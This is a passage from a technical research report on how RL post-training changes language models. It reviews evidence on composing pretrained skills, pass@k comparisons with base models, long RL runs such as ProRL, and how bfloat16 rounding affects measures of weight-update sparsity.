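The view is more plausible if it predicts gradual change rather than sudden change. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the new circuit grew for thousands of steps before accuracy jumped. A language model's accuracy might not jump at all, because the old and new circuits could give the same answers on most problems. A large model also has many mechanisms, which would presumably change at different times, so even abrupt individual changes would look smooth overall. In a small-scale example from Du and colleagues, the overlap between the model's active features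 and those of the starting model fell steadily from 1.0 to 0.716 over 600 steps. The mix of active features changed, but a circuit can keep working while different features are active around it.

A sudden jump in reward would be poor evidence that training had replaced the pretrained mechanisms, since it can have other causes. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's performance jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum response length.

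Nanda and colleagues could not predict when their network would switch, and they could measure its progress only because they already knew the finished circuit. In a language model, researchers would know only the old circuit. They could still disable it at successive checkpoints and record how much the model's accuracy drops. If the drop shrinks steadily while the intact model performs as well as before, the model is becoming less dependent on that circuit. The model might still be using it, though, because a normally inactive backup could take over when the circuit is disabled.

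## The case that the parts persist and their arrangement changes

RL could teach a model to combine its circuits from pretraining in new ways. The model could then do things its base model practically never does while still depending on every one of those circuits, so disabling them one at a time would miss the change. This fuller form of the orchestration view goes beyond Venhoff and colleagues' split between operations and the heuristics that trigger them, because it also allows RL to build new procedures out of old operations.

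### An old signal with a new effect

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin et al., 2025) found a direction in a base model's activations that makes a reasoning model backtrack but doesn't have this effect on the base model. The base model was Llama-3.1-8B, and the reasoning model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek-AI made by finetuning the base model on R1's outputs.

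The distilled model first answered 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked, meaning that it dropped a line of reasoning or a candidate answer and tried something else. Both models then read this same text. For each model, the researchers took hidden states at layer 10 from about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, and subtracted the average over all sampled positions:

$$v=\mathrm{mean}(h_{\text{before backtracking}})-\mathrm{mean}(h_{\text{all}})$$

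These tokens usually fall at the start of the preceding sentence, so the vector captures something present before the model writes "Wait."

The two models' vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Adding either vector to the distilled model's activations made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, and the base model's vector worked about as well as the distilled model's own. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The effect on the distilled model was clearly larger than that of random noise or of vectors from other kinds of reasoning sentences, although noise had some effect. When the researchers converted the base model's vector directly into token scores, it didn't favor "wait" or "but," so it doesn't simply promote those words.

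This is evidence of both reuse and novelty. Fine-tuning didn't have to create the signal, because pretraining already had. But the base model has nearly the same signal and doesn't use it, so fine-tuning must have changed something in the later layers that respond to it. That change could be a new circuit, or it could be as small as making the model more likely to write "Wait" in the middle of a solution, which ordinary documents rarely call for. A probe for the direction wouldn't reveal the change, because it would find the direction in both models.

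Ward and colleagues describe their result as mainly an existence proof. They studied one pair of models, and the direction is only part of the mechanism, since the model sometimes backtracks without it and often doesn't backtrack when it is present. The reasoning model also learned by imitating R1's text and never went through RL. Venhoff and colleagues' steering worked far better for RL-trained models than for distilled ones, so the new response to the old signal may be specific to training by imitation.

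### Learning to compose functions

The best-known evidence on RL itself is behavioral. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught 25 string-transforming functions, with meaningless names such as func_2, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They collected the model's correct answers while it could see a function's definition, then fine-tuned it on those answers with the definition removed, so it had to memorize what each name meant.

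Three of the functions make a good example. Func_2 removes vowels, func_14 doubles every character, and func_10 alternates lower and upper case. To find func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek"))), one works from the inside out:

$$\text{htoek}\ \xrightarrow{\text{func\_2}}\ \text{htk}\ \xrightarrow{\text{func\_14}}\ \text{hhttkk}\ \xrightarrow{\text{func\_10}}\ \text{hHtTkK}$$

The model that had learned only single functions alternated the case of the original string and stopped, answering "hToEk." After RL on single functions, it answered "hTk," leaving out the doubling. After RL on pairs of functions, it got the right answer, though it repeated parts of the derivation many times.

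During RL, the model saw only the functions' names and received a reward of 1 for a correct final string. The researchers trained it on compositions from one set of functions and tested it on compositions from another, so it couldn't succeed by remembering particular pairs. RL on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on deeper compositions. RL on pairs brought accuracy to 64% on pairs, 27% on triples and about 15% on compositions of four functions.

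Supervised training on the same pairs did much worse. Several rounds of rejection fine-tuning, in which the model trains on its own correct solutions, reached only 15% on pairs and never more than 2.6% on triples. One possible reason is that rejection fine-tuning discards failed responses, while RL makes them less likely.

The errors changed too. On triples, the models without RL on pairs mostly ignored part of the composition or misread the nesting. After RL on pairs, the model no longer ignored the composition, and in 55% of its responses it handled the structure correctly but got a single function wrong. We would expect this if RL had added a way to arrange the parts and left the parts about as reliable as before.

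The new ability also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the elementary skills for both tasks, then trained it with RL only on the string task. Its accuracy on Countdown problems with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35% when the RL included pairs of functions, but only to about 20% when it didn't. A model without the elementary Countdown skills failed completely, even after RL on pairs.

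Part of this result fits the sharpening view, because the model could already solve many pairs with enough attempts, which gave RL successes to reinforce. The results for deeper compositions fit less well. At five functions, the RL-trained model's lead over its starting point grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024, whereas under pure sharpening the lead would shrink with more attempts.

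*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* objects that RL on a large pretrained model may only amplify ways of composing that pretraining already supports. Llama-3.1 was presumably trained on a lot of code with nested function calls. Fine-tuning on single functions might even have taught it to stop after one function, but rejection fine-tuning on pairs should have undone that habit, and it barely helped.

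Other results mostly agree that the training problems have to require composition. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that mastered two mathematical skills through RL usually failed problems that required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on single skills transfers poorly to combined tasks, while training on combined tasks improves the single skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) tested larger models on chains of mathematics problems, where the answer to one problem is used in the next. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.4% on chains of three after RL on chains of two, compared with 58.5% after RL on the original problems.

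Researchers still disagree about whether RL itself supplies the ability to compose. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) studied program synthesis in models of up to 32 billion parameters and concluded that SFT installs this ability. A few SFT examples with no shortcut were enough, and RL maintained the ability without extending it to deeper compositions. Krishnamurthy and colleagues likewise saw no composition after RL when SFT had covered only the separate parts.

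### What the base model has to supply

Starting from a model with known pretraining data would settle some of this. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models of 100 million parameters from scratch on arithmetic word problems. They generated each problem from a graph of its quantities, so they could check every step of a solution as well as the answer.

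Pretraining used 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. On new problems in this range, RL raised pass@1 and left pass@128 unchanged, as in pure sharpening. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, raised pass@128 on problems beyond the pretraining range by as much as 42 points. This training also improved results on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The gains disappeared when the RL problems were too easy or too hard.

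In another experiment, pretraining covered problems of every length in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, but only two-operation problems in a second setting. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, RL on both settings did not produce transfer to the second. At 1%, RL succeeded even on 20-operation problems in that setting. So pretraining had to supply the elementary steps in each setting, but a few short examples were enough.

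These models also received a lot of RL for their size. RL used 200,000 problems with six rollouts each. If every rollout had the full 2,048 tokens, the paper's cost formula gives

$$\tfrac{5}{3}\times200{,}000\times6\times2{,}048\approx4.1\times10^{9}$$

equivalent pretraining tokens, for an RL compute share of up to 41%. That is far above the shares in the studies of model internals. Even at that level, gains still depended on skills from pretraining. But the models were tiny and knew only arithmetic problems, and the researchers checked their written steps without examining their circuits.

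If RL builds on existing skills, measuring those skills beforehand should help predict its results. Qu proposes measuring how often the base model produces a complete solution and how reliably it performs each elementary skill alone. If the model can do both, RL should mainly make it produce complete solutions more reliably. If it has the skills but produces no complete solutions, it has to learn to combine them. If it lacks a skill, it may need supervised training before RL.

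The test used two operations on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and applying G to that gives 12134. Qu trained three small models on F alone or on both operations, sometimes followed by 100 or 300 worked compositions, and then ran 150 GRPO updates on each checkpoint. The table gives pass@1 on 150 new compositions before and after RL, averaged over three runs.

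| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 compositions | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 compositions | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 compositions | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

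The third row shows that such predictions can fail badly. Before RL, all three checkpoints performed F and G almost perfectly, and none solved any test composition in 64 attempts per problem. Yet RL raised Gemma to 47.6% and left the others at zero. The likely reason, which Qu found afterward, is that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which gave RL some correct solutions to reinforce. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't establish that measuring elementary skills improves predictions over counting complete solutions alone.

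### Is this a separate view?

The orchestration view becomes unfalsifiable if the parts are small enough, because a base model can already write every token, so any behavior would count as a new arrangement of old parts. The sharpening view can also fit much of the evidence if it is applied to single steps instead of whole responses.

To test the orchestration view, researchers would have to list the parts before RL begins and find an intervention that disables each one. If the view is right, disabling a part that a composite task requires should make the trained model worse at that task. On the reorganization view, performance might not drop, because RL may have replaced the part. The orchestration view also implies that a heavily trained model will have some successes that don't appear in any feasible number of samples from its base model, whereas the crude sharpening view predicts that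 all of them will.

The view would also be wrong if RL routinely creates parts that nothing in the base model resembles. So far the evidence supports the view. In OMEGA, accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a qualitatively new strategy. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a similar limit in programming tasks that involve simulating moving objects, where models could combine skills they had learned but could not handle qualitatively new kinds of motion. Neither result is strong evidence about RL at the scale of pretraining, which would give a model far more chances to find something new.

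This report's definition suggests that an arrangement of parts has become a mechanism itself once it causes the behavior without relying on the old parts. Suppose a model computes $g(f(x))$, and researchers replace its internal representation of $f(x)$ with the one for $f(x')$. If the answer changes to $g(f(x'))$, the model still uses the parts in sequence. If the answer stays the same and no backup route explains it, the model probably computes the composition directly. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, distinguish compositional and direct mechanisms in language models, so a direct route needn't come from RL.

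*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* suggests that long RL can move a model in that direction. The researchers pretrained a 12-layer transformer on single replacements of letters, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a." RL then rewarded it for reducing a long string to a target letter within 256 tokens. At first the model mostly used the replacements from pretraining. From about iteration 5,000, it increasingly merged several into one step, for example by replacing "bae" directly with "a" instead of writing "bc" first. By about iteration 12,500, merged steps were more common than single ones. On the two hardest groups of problems, the pretrained model solved none in 1,024 attempts per problem, while the RL-trained model could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

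RL still depended on what the model had learned in pretraining, and produced merged steps only when pretraining had included enough runs of consecutive reductions. A control with a similar overall number of reductions but shorter runs did much worse. In another experiment, Qwen3-4B learned to merge steps when simplifying logical circuits. It applied one type of merged step correctly on 7 of 9 circuits although neither SFT nor RL had required it, so simple memorization is an unlikely explanation.

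The network could still compute "bc" between layers when it skips writing that step, and the researchers checked only the written steps, not the activations. But if the merged step does come to work without its parts, further RL could turn orchestration into reorganization. The orchestration view might then hold for a model partway through training but no longer hold at parity.

### What the view predicts at parity

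The orchestration view predicts that after RL with as much compute as pretraining, tests of single parts will still pass while predictions of whole behaviors from the base model will fail. A probe for an intermediate result would still work, and disabling the circuit that computes that result would still break every task that needs it. But researchers who sampled the base model thousands of times, or measured each of its skills separately, would fail to anticipate many of the procedures the RL-trained model uses.

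How a model arranges the parts could matter as much as whether it has them. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) followed models through RL on Countdown and sorted their solutions by the shape of the calculation. The models mastered shallow, balanced calculations before deep, lopsided ones, and they remained weak on some shapes even when depth was equal. Knowing which operations a model can perform wouldn't have been enough to predict these differences.

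Tests of single parts wouldn't be enough to judge this view. Sharpening would also lead models to pass them, and failing them wouldn't necessarily refute the view. Qu's checkpoints trained on F and 300 compositions scored at most 1% when asked to perform G alone, yet used G correctly inside some complete solutions. They may have learned G only as part of a larger procedure, or the isolated question may have failed to trigger a skill they had. Researchers would therefore need to test each part both alone and inside the tasks that use it.

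## Whether prolonged training reaches problems the base model cannot solve

Few researchers have looked inside a model after a long RL run. Most have counted the problems it can solve before and after training, usually with pass@k. If the sharpening view is right, a base model given enough attempts should solve nearly every problem that its RL-trained version can. The best-known test supported this prediction, but it used only short RL runs.

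### Base models catch up at high k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and versions of them that other developers had trained with RL directly from the base model. They tested each pair on six benchmarks, from GSM8K's grade-school problems to the AIME 2024 competition, using the same prompt for both models and no worked examples. They sampled 128 or 1,024 responses per problem, depending on the benchmark.

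The RL-trained models did better at k = 1, but their base models caught up once k reached the tens or hundreds, and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version at k = 128. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two RL-trained models known for strong AIME results, were nearly 30% ahead of their base models at k = 1 but fell behind as k grew. The pattern was the same in programming and visual reasoning, although most of the starting models there had already been instruction-tuned.

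Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it at three points during the run. The new problems in the table come from the same collection.

| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
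| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

From step 150 to step 450, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 points on new ones, while pass@256 fell on both. The run went through its 2,000 problems about 29 times, so overfitting to a small dataset may explain part of the decline in pass@256. The run was also tiny, with each step using 1,024 rollouts of at most 8,192 tokens. If pretraining used one trillion tokens, the RL compute share was at most 0.5%.

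The RL-trained models solved almost no problems that their starting models missed. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base models could already produce all the reasoning that the RL-trained models used. Their most direct evidence is that the base model assigned a high probability to the RL-trained model's responses, but they checked this on only two problems.

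*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same crossover in a newer model, Qwen3-14B. After 200 RL steps, pass@1 had risen by 2.1 points and pass@4 through pass@16 by about 4.8, but the starting model solved more problems at pass@64.

### Longer runs on more kinds of problems

Nvidia's ProRL project trained a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, for thousands of steps on a much broader mix of tasks. A follow-up report, *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), describes the recipe. The data were 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. For most of the training, the researchers sampled 16 rollouts per problem. They used a high temperature to keep the responses varied, and filtered out problems that the model solved in all of its rollouts or in none. They also raised the upper clipping limit so that unlikely tokens could gain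 probability faster.

Their KL coefficient was 0.0001, a tenth of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's. When scores on validation problems dropped or stopped improving, they reset training by making the current model the new reference, which weakens the KL penalty, and clearing the optimizer's stored state. Scores on programming problems had dropped sharply when they continued the first run without a reset, and a reset reversed the drop. The full training took eight successive runs and about 16,000 GPU hours.

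Average scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming, 25.1% in science, 18.1% in instruction following and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The puzzle figure probably overstates the gain in reasoning, because the starting model put its answers in a box when the puzzles required answer tags. It scored badly even on simple arithmetic as a result, and RL easily corrected this formatting error. In the harder puzzle categories, the trained model often made no meaningful progress.

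*RL Grokking Recipe* cites ProRL as evidence that RL can expand a model's reasoning on tasks where the starting model does poorly, specifically two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. But the starting model could score zero at every k on such a puzzle because of formatting alone. A checker that looks for answer tags will reject a correct answer in a box, however many times the model gives it.

ProRL started from a small Qwen model into which DeepSeek-AI had already distilled R1, which also limits what we can conclude from it. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 clearly outperformed its base model at every value of k they tested. Reasoning that the base model lacked may therefore have come from R1, so comparing ProRL with the distilled model doesn't show what RL alone could add to a base model. Wu and colleagues also found that a later ProRL checkpoint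 lost more solved questions than it gained.

ProRL's second version is probably the heaviest RL run among these studies. It trained for 3,000 steps, each with 8,192 rollouts of up to 8,192 tokens, for a total of at most about 200 billion tokens. It also discarded more than half of the rollouts it generated. Including the discarded rollouts and the KL penalty, the RL compute share is at most about 43% if pretraining used one trillion tokens, or 4% if it used ten trillion. The ten trillion figure is probably closer for a Qwen model.

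Performance then stalled. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training from the 3,000-step checkpoint in two separate runs. One kept the previous 16 rollouts per problem, and the other used 512 rollouts per problem with a quarter as many problems per step.

| Training after step 3,000 | Rollouts generated | Hours | Mathematics | Programming | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
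| None | none | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 535 steps, 16 rollouts per problem | 10.4 million | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 107 steps, 512 rollouts per problem | 11.2 million | 98 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 191 steps, 512 rollouts per problem | 20.0 million | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

A correct response with a probability of 1% is missing from a group of 16 rollouts 85% of the time, but from a group of 512 only 0.6% of the time. When it is missing, training can shift probability from it to the responses in the group. Liu and colleagues prove that this harm shrinks as the group grows, but their proof covers a single update and treats each response as one token.

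The gains are small, between 1.3 and 2.2 points, and the researchers didn't report pass@k at high k. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that RL reached new problems. It does suggest that the plateau came partly from the recipe, so a stalled run doesn't show that the model can learn nothing more from RL.

### A puzzle that went from zero to nearly 100%

The clearest case of RL teaching a model to solve problems that had seemed out of reach comes from DELTA, the programming tasks in *RL Grokking Recipe*. The paper turns Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the colored tape they carry, into a small programming language with new syntax and new puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions during pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept robots whose tape contains a certain pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct,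 solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each.

Ordinary GRPO made no progress, because a program earned a reward only if it passed every test, and none did. The researchers then rewarded programs for the fraction of tests they passed. This reward stopped rising after about 100 steps, with fewer than 1% of programs passing every test. The researchers then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose sharply, and the final model solved nearly all the test problems.

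The researchers call this jump grokking, but it differs from the original kind. Nanda and colleagues' network already answered its training examples correctly before the general circuit took over. The Manufactoria model was still failing its training problems before the jump, so it had no working solution for a new circuit to displace.

Steady progress inside the network could also produce a sudden jump in reward, because the amount of useful feedback grows with the success rate. At a success rate of 0.1%, only 1.6% of groups of 16 rollouts contain a success, and the rest contribute nothing to training. At 10%, 81% of groups contain one, so training gets about fifty times as much useful feedback.

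Partial credit never produced a complete solution on a harder Manufactoria family. Practice on another pattern-matching family could replace the partial-credit stage, but practice on an equally difficult family that treated colors as binary digits could not. This suggests that the model needed particular skills before it could find complete solutions. The researchers argue that the puzzles need different strategies from ordinary programming. But Manufactoria programs resemble finite-state machines, a standard topic in computer science, so the model may have already known a suitable algorithm and only needed to learn how to express it in the new language.

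### Lucky guesses

A model can get the right answer by bad reasoning, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such guesses make base models look better than they are. It proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts a response only if both its answer and its chain of reasoning are correct.

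They used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to judge the reasoning and checked its reliability by hand. By this measure DAPO-32B, one of the models Yue and colleagues had tested, beat its base model at every K up to 1,024. Wen and colleagues also explain why an answer-only reward can favor good reasoning. Let $p_c$ be the share of responses with correct reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that flawed reasoning does. In a large group, the average GRPO advantage of a response with correct reasoning is

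$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If 20% of responses reason correctly, with $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.1$, this comes to about +1.46, compared with −0.36 for responses with flawed reasoning. RL then makes correct reasoning more common, as it should whenever $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$. But it can do this by reinforcing correct reasoning that the base model already produces occasionally, so the theorem is compatible with sharpening.

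Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection that a model can reach a correct answer by luck. For each model, they read the solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. They found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the RL-trained model's. On a filtered set of AIME problems, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The crossover also appeared in programming, where, they point out, a program can hardly pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

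Judging reasoning is difficult even for people. Yue and colleagues print two base-model solutions as correct, but one of them contains two arithmetic errors. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, and it adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. Both totals are 100 too low, so the errors cancel when the model subtracts one from the other, and it reaches the right answer. The method is sound, but a strict judge would reject the solution.

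The judge's strictness could also have exaggerated the benefit of RL in Wen and colleagues' result, if it was more likely to reject valid solutions from the base model because they were less orderly. But they also cite another team's model whose pass@k improved at k up to 1,024. Its lead lasted on recent programming problems, where guessing is unlikely to explain it. The crossover therefore isn't universal, even when the answers are hard to guess.

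### What a zero can establish

If a model fails every attempt at a problem, its true success rate may still be above zero. Suppose the rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent. The chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$, and setting that to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 128 failures, the upper bound on the success rate is 2.3%, and after 1,024 it is 0.29%, or about one success in 340 attempts. At that rate, RL with 16 rollouts per problem would produce, on average, one success to reinforce in only about 21 passes over the data. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million failures.

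Pooling the Manufactoria problems gives a tighter bound on the starting model's average success rate. The model failed all of its 12,800 or more attempts, so the rate was probably below 0.023%. But at 0.023%, the roughly 346,000 rollouts in the 450 steps before the jump would have included about 80 successes. The zero at pass@128 therefore doesn't rule out that RL amplified rare successes, though the failure of ordinary GRPO suggests that partial credit helped.

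The same caution applies to problems that a model seems to lose the ability to solve during RL. A trained model that fails all 1,024 attempts may still have a small chance of solving the problem, so some of these apparent losses are presumably bad luck.

### Why coverage shrinks in some runs

In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps and kept falling. The decline was steady across several benchmarks, so chance can't easily explain it. Training concentrated on problems that the base model already solved often. When the researchers instead trained only on problems with low success rates, and used a different form of KL penalty meant to preserve earlier behavior, pass@k at high k rose throughout training.

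An ordinary KL penalty may not help. When Yue and colleagues added one with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower than without it. Increasing exploration by raising the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 slightly improved pass@k at high k, though the base model still scored higher.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, suggest that SFT, rather than RL, narrows a model's range. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied RL to intermediate checkpoints. Applying RL directly to a checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K, while RL after SFT raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. Direct RL raised pass@1 from about 2% to 18% even on a checkpoint that had seen only 4 billion tokens.

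These results are compatible with the crossover Yue and colleagues found, because the results stop at k = 32 and base models sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to catch up with the RL-trained models. SFT can't fully explain shrinking coverage, because Yue and colleagues' RL-trained mathematics models had no separate SFT stage and their base models still overtook them.

The early results are fragile, too. A companion blog post, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), says that some runs on checkpoints with 4 to 10 billion tokens of pretraining didn't improve at all, and that the reported results are the best of four runs. On the harder MATH benchmark, direct RL helped but didn't catch up with SFT. What RL could achieve still depended heavily on pretraining, since adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text at that stage closed the gap. By contrast, a model four times as large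 gained no more from RL than the small one did.

This setup could make it practical to run experiments in which RL uses nearly as much compute as pretraining. For a checkpoint pretrained on 4 billion tokens, RL compute would equal pretraining compute after about 3 billion rollout tokens. However, such a model has had little time to develop mechanisms that RL could preserve or replace.

### From solved problems to mechanisms

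Even a complete list of the problems a model can solve would not show how it solves them. When a model starts to solve a new kind of puzzle, RL may have built a new circuit, made existing ones more reliable, or changed the order in which the model uses them. Neither the ProRL reports nor the DELTA study disables the base model's circuits in the trained model to test which of these happened.

RL could also replace a mechanism without making any new problem solvable. If a base model always gets a certain kind of sum right, its pass@k on those sums is 100% at every k, and it stays at 100% if RL replaces the circuit responsible with a different one that works equally well. So the presence or absence of Yue and colleagues' crossover after RL at the scale of pretraining wouldn't show whether the base model's mechanisms had survived.

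## What sparse weight updates do and do not show

Comparing a model's weights before and after RL gives more direct evidence about its mechanisms than counting the problems it solves. RL often leaves most of the stored weights exactly the same, which is some evidence that most circuits are still intact. This evidence is limited because much of the stability comes from how computers round numbers, and because a circuit can change its role while most of its weights stay the same.

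Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, measured update sparsity, the fraction of stored weights that a stage of training leaves unchanged:

$$\text{sparsity}=1-\frac{\#\{i:\ |\theta_i^1-\theta_i^0|>10^{-5}\}}{n}$$

Here $\theta^0$ and $\theta^1$ are the weights before and after training, and $n$ is the number of weights. RL left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged in ten publicly released models, compared with 6% to 15% after SFT. Six of the ten, including the one at 96%, learned from fixed datasets of responses. In the four that trained on their own responses, 68.5% to 86% of the weights were unchanged. The 86% is for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, after more than 8,000 steps.

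The 14% that did change still amounts to about 94 billion of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 671 billion weights. The changes are also too spread out for researchers to check only a few places. In the models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined layer by layer, nearly every weight matrix changed to a similar degree, except in the normalization layers, which hardly changed.

Sparsity seems to depend more on the training data than on RL itself. When Mukherjee and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train a model on its own correct responses, about 91% of the weights stayed the same. Preference training on unfamiliar responses left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty from a GRPO run lowered the unchanged share only slightly, from 69.8% to 68.8%.

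They also trained models a second time from the same starting point, but froze every weight that the first run had left unchanged. With PRIME, an RL method that also scores intermediate steps, the second model did slightly better than the first on MATH500, 72.2% to 69.8%, and 90.5% of its weights matched the first model's. About 80% of the weights were frozen and therefore matched automatically, so only about half of the weights that could move ended up at the same value.

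All the weights matched within a looser tolerance of $10^{-4}$, but the PRIME run had fewer than 400 steps. If each step moved a weight by about $10^{-6}$ in a random direction, the weight would typically have drifted by only $2\times10^{-5}$, so most weights would also have matched the *starting* model within that tolerance.

### How rounding hides small changes

Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with seven bits for precision. Between 1/128 and 1/64, a range that includes 0.01, neighboring bfloat16 values are

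$$2^{-7}\times2^{-7}=2^{-14}\approx6.1\times10^{-5}$$

apart. A weight that starts at one of these values has to move about half that distance, $3.05\times10^{-5}$, before it rounds to the next one. Adam, the usual optimizer, moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate in a typical step. If each step is $10^{-6}$, about 30 of them have to agree in direction before the stored weight changes. If the steps have random directions, drifting that far takes about $30^2=900$ of them. Near 0.1 the spacing is eight times as wide, so about 240 steps have to agree.

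Whether small updates accumulate depends on the numerical format of the weights they are added to. Most RL systems keep a second copy of the weights in a 32-bit format, add each update to that copy, and round it to bfloat16 to run the model. The 32-bit copy preserves changes too small to show up in bfloat16. If a developer instead updates the bfloat16 weights directly, rounding discards these changes, and training needs a larger learning rate to compensate, according to *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026).

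Altaf (2026) describes making this mistake in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*. In early fine-tuning runs that updated bfloat16 weights directly, 77% to 98% of the weights never changed. In later runs with 32-bit weights, at most about one in 100,000 stayed the same. None of these runs used RL on the model's own responses, so rounding can produce high sparsity without such RL.

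Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, but about 99% of the bfloat16 weights didn't change. A bfloat16 weight $w$ changes only if the update is larger than roughly $|w|/256$. The learning rate has the most influence on how many updates are that large, and in these experiments, rates above about $5\times10^{-6}$ made training unstable. So the learning rates that keep RL stable also make most updates too small to change the bfloat16 weights in one step.

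*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao et al., 2026) compared number formats during GRPO training of a 30-billion-parameter model. The share of weights that appeared to change in an average step depended almost entirely on the format.

| Format | Bits for precision | Weights changed per step |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 23 | 99.46% |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 10 | 2.43% |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 7 | 0.61% |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 2 or 3 | 0.07% |

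These figures describe single steps, while Mukherjee and colleagues compared the weights at the start and end of a run. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Hu and colleagues found that as training went on, fewer bfloat16 weights changed at each step, but the number that had changed at least once kept growing.

### A measure that accounts for precision

A fixed tolerance of $10^{-5}$ doesn't suit bfloat16, because the spacing between values depends on their size. Below about 0.002, neighboring values are less than $10^{-5}$ apart, so a weight can move to the next value and still count as unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, therefore count a weight as unchanged only if

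$$|\hat w-w|\le10^{-3}\max(|w|,|\hat w|)$$

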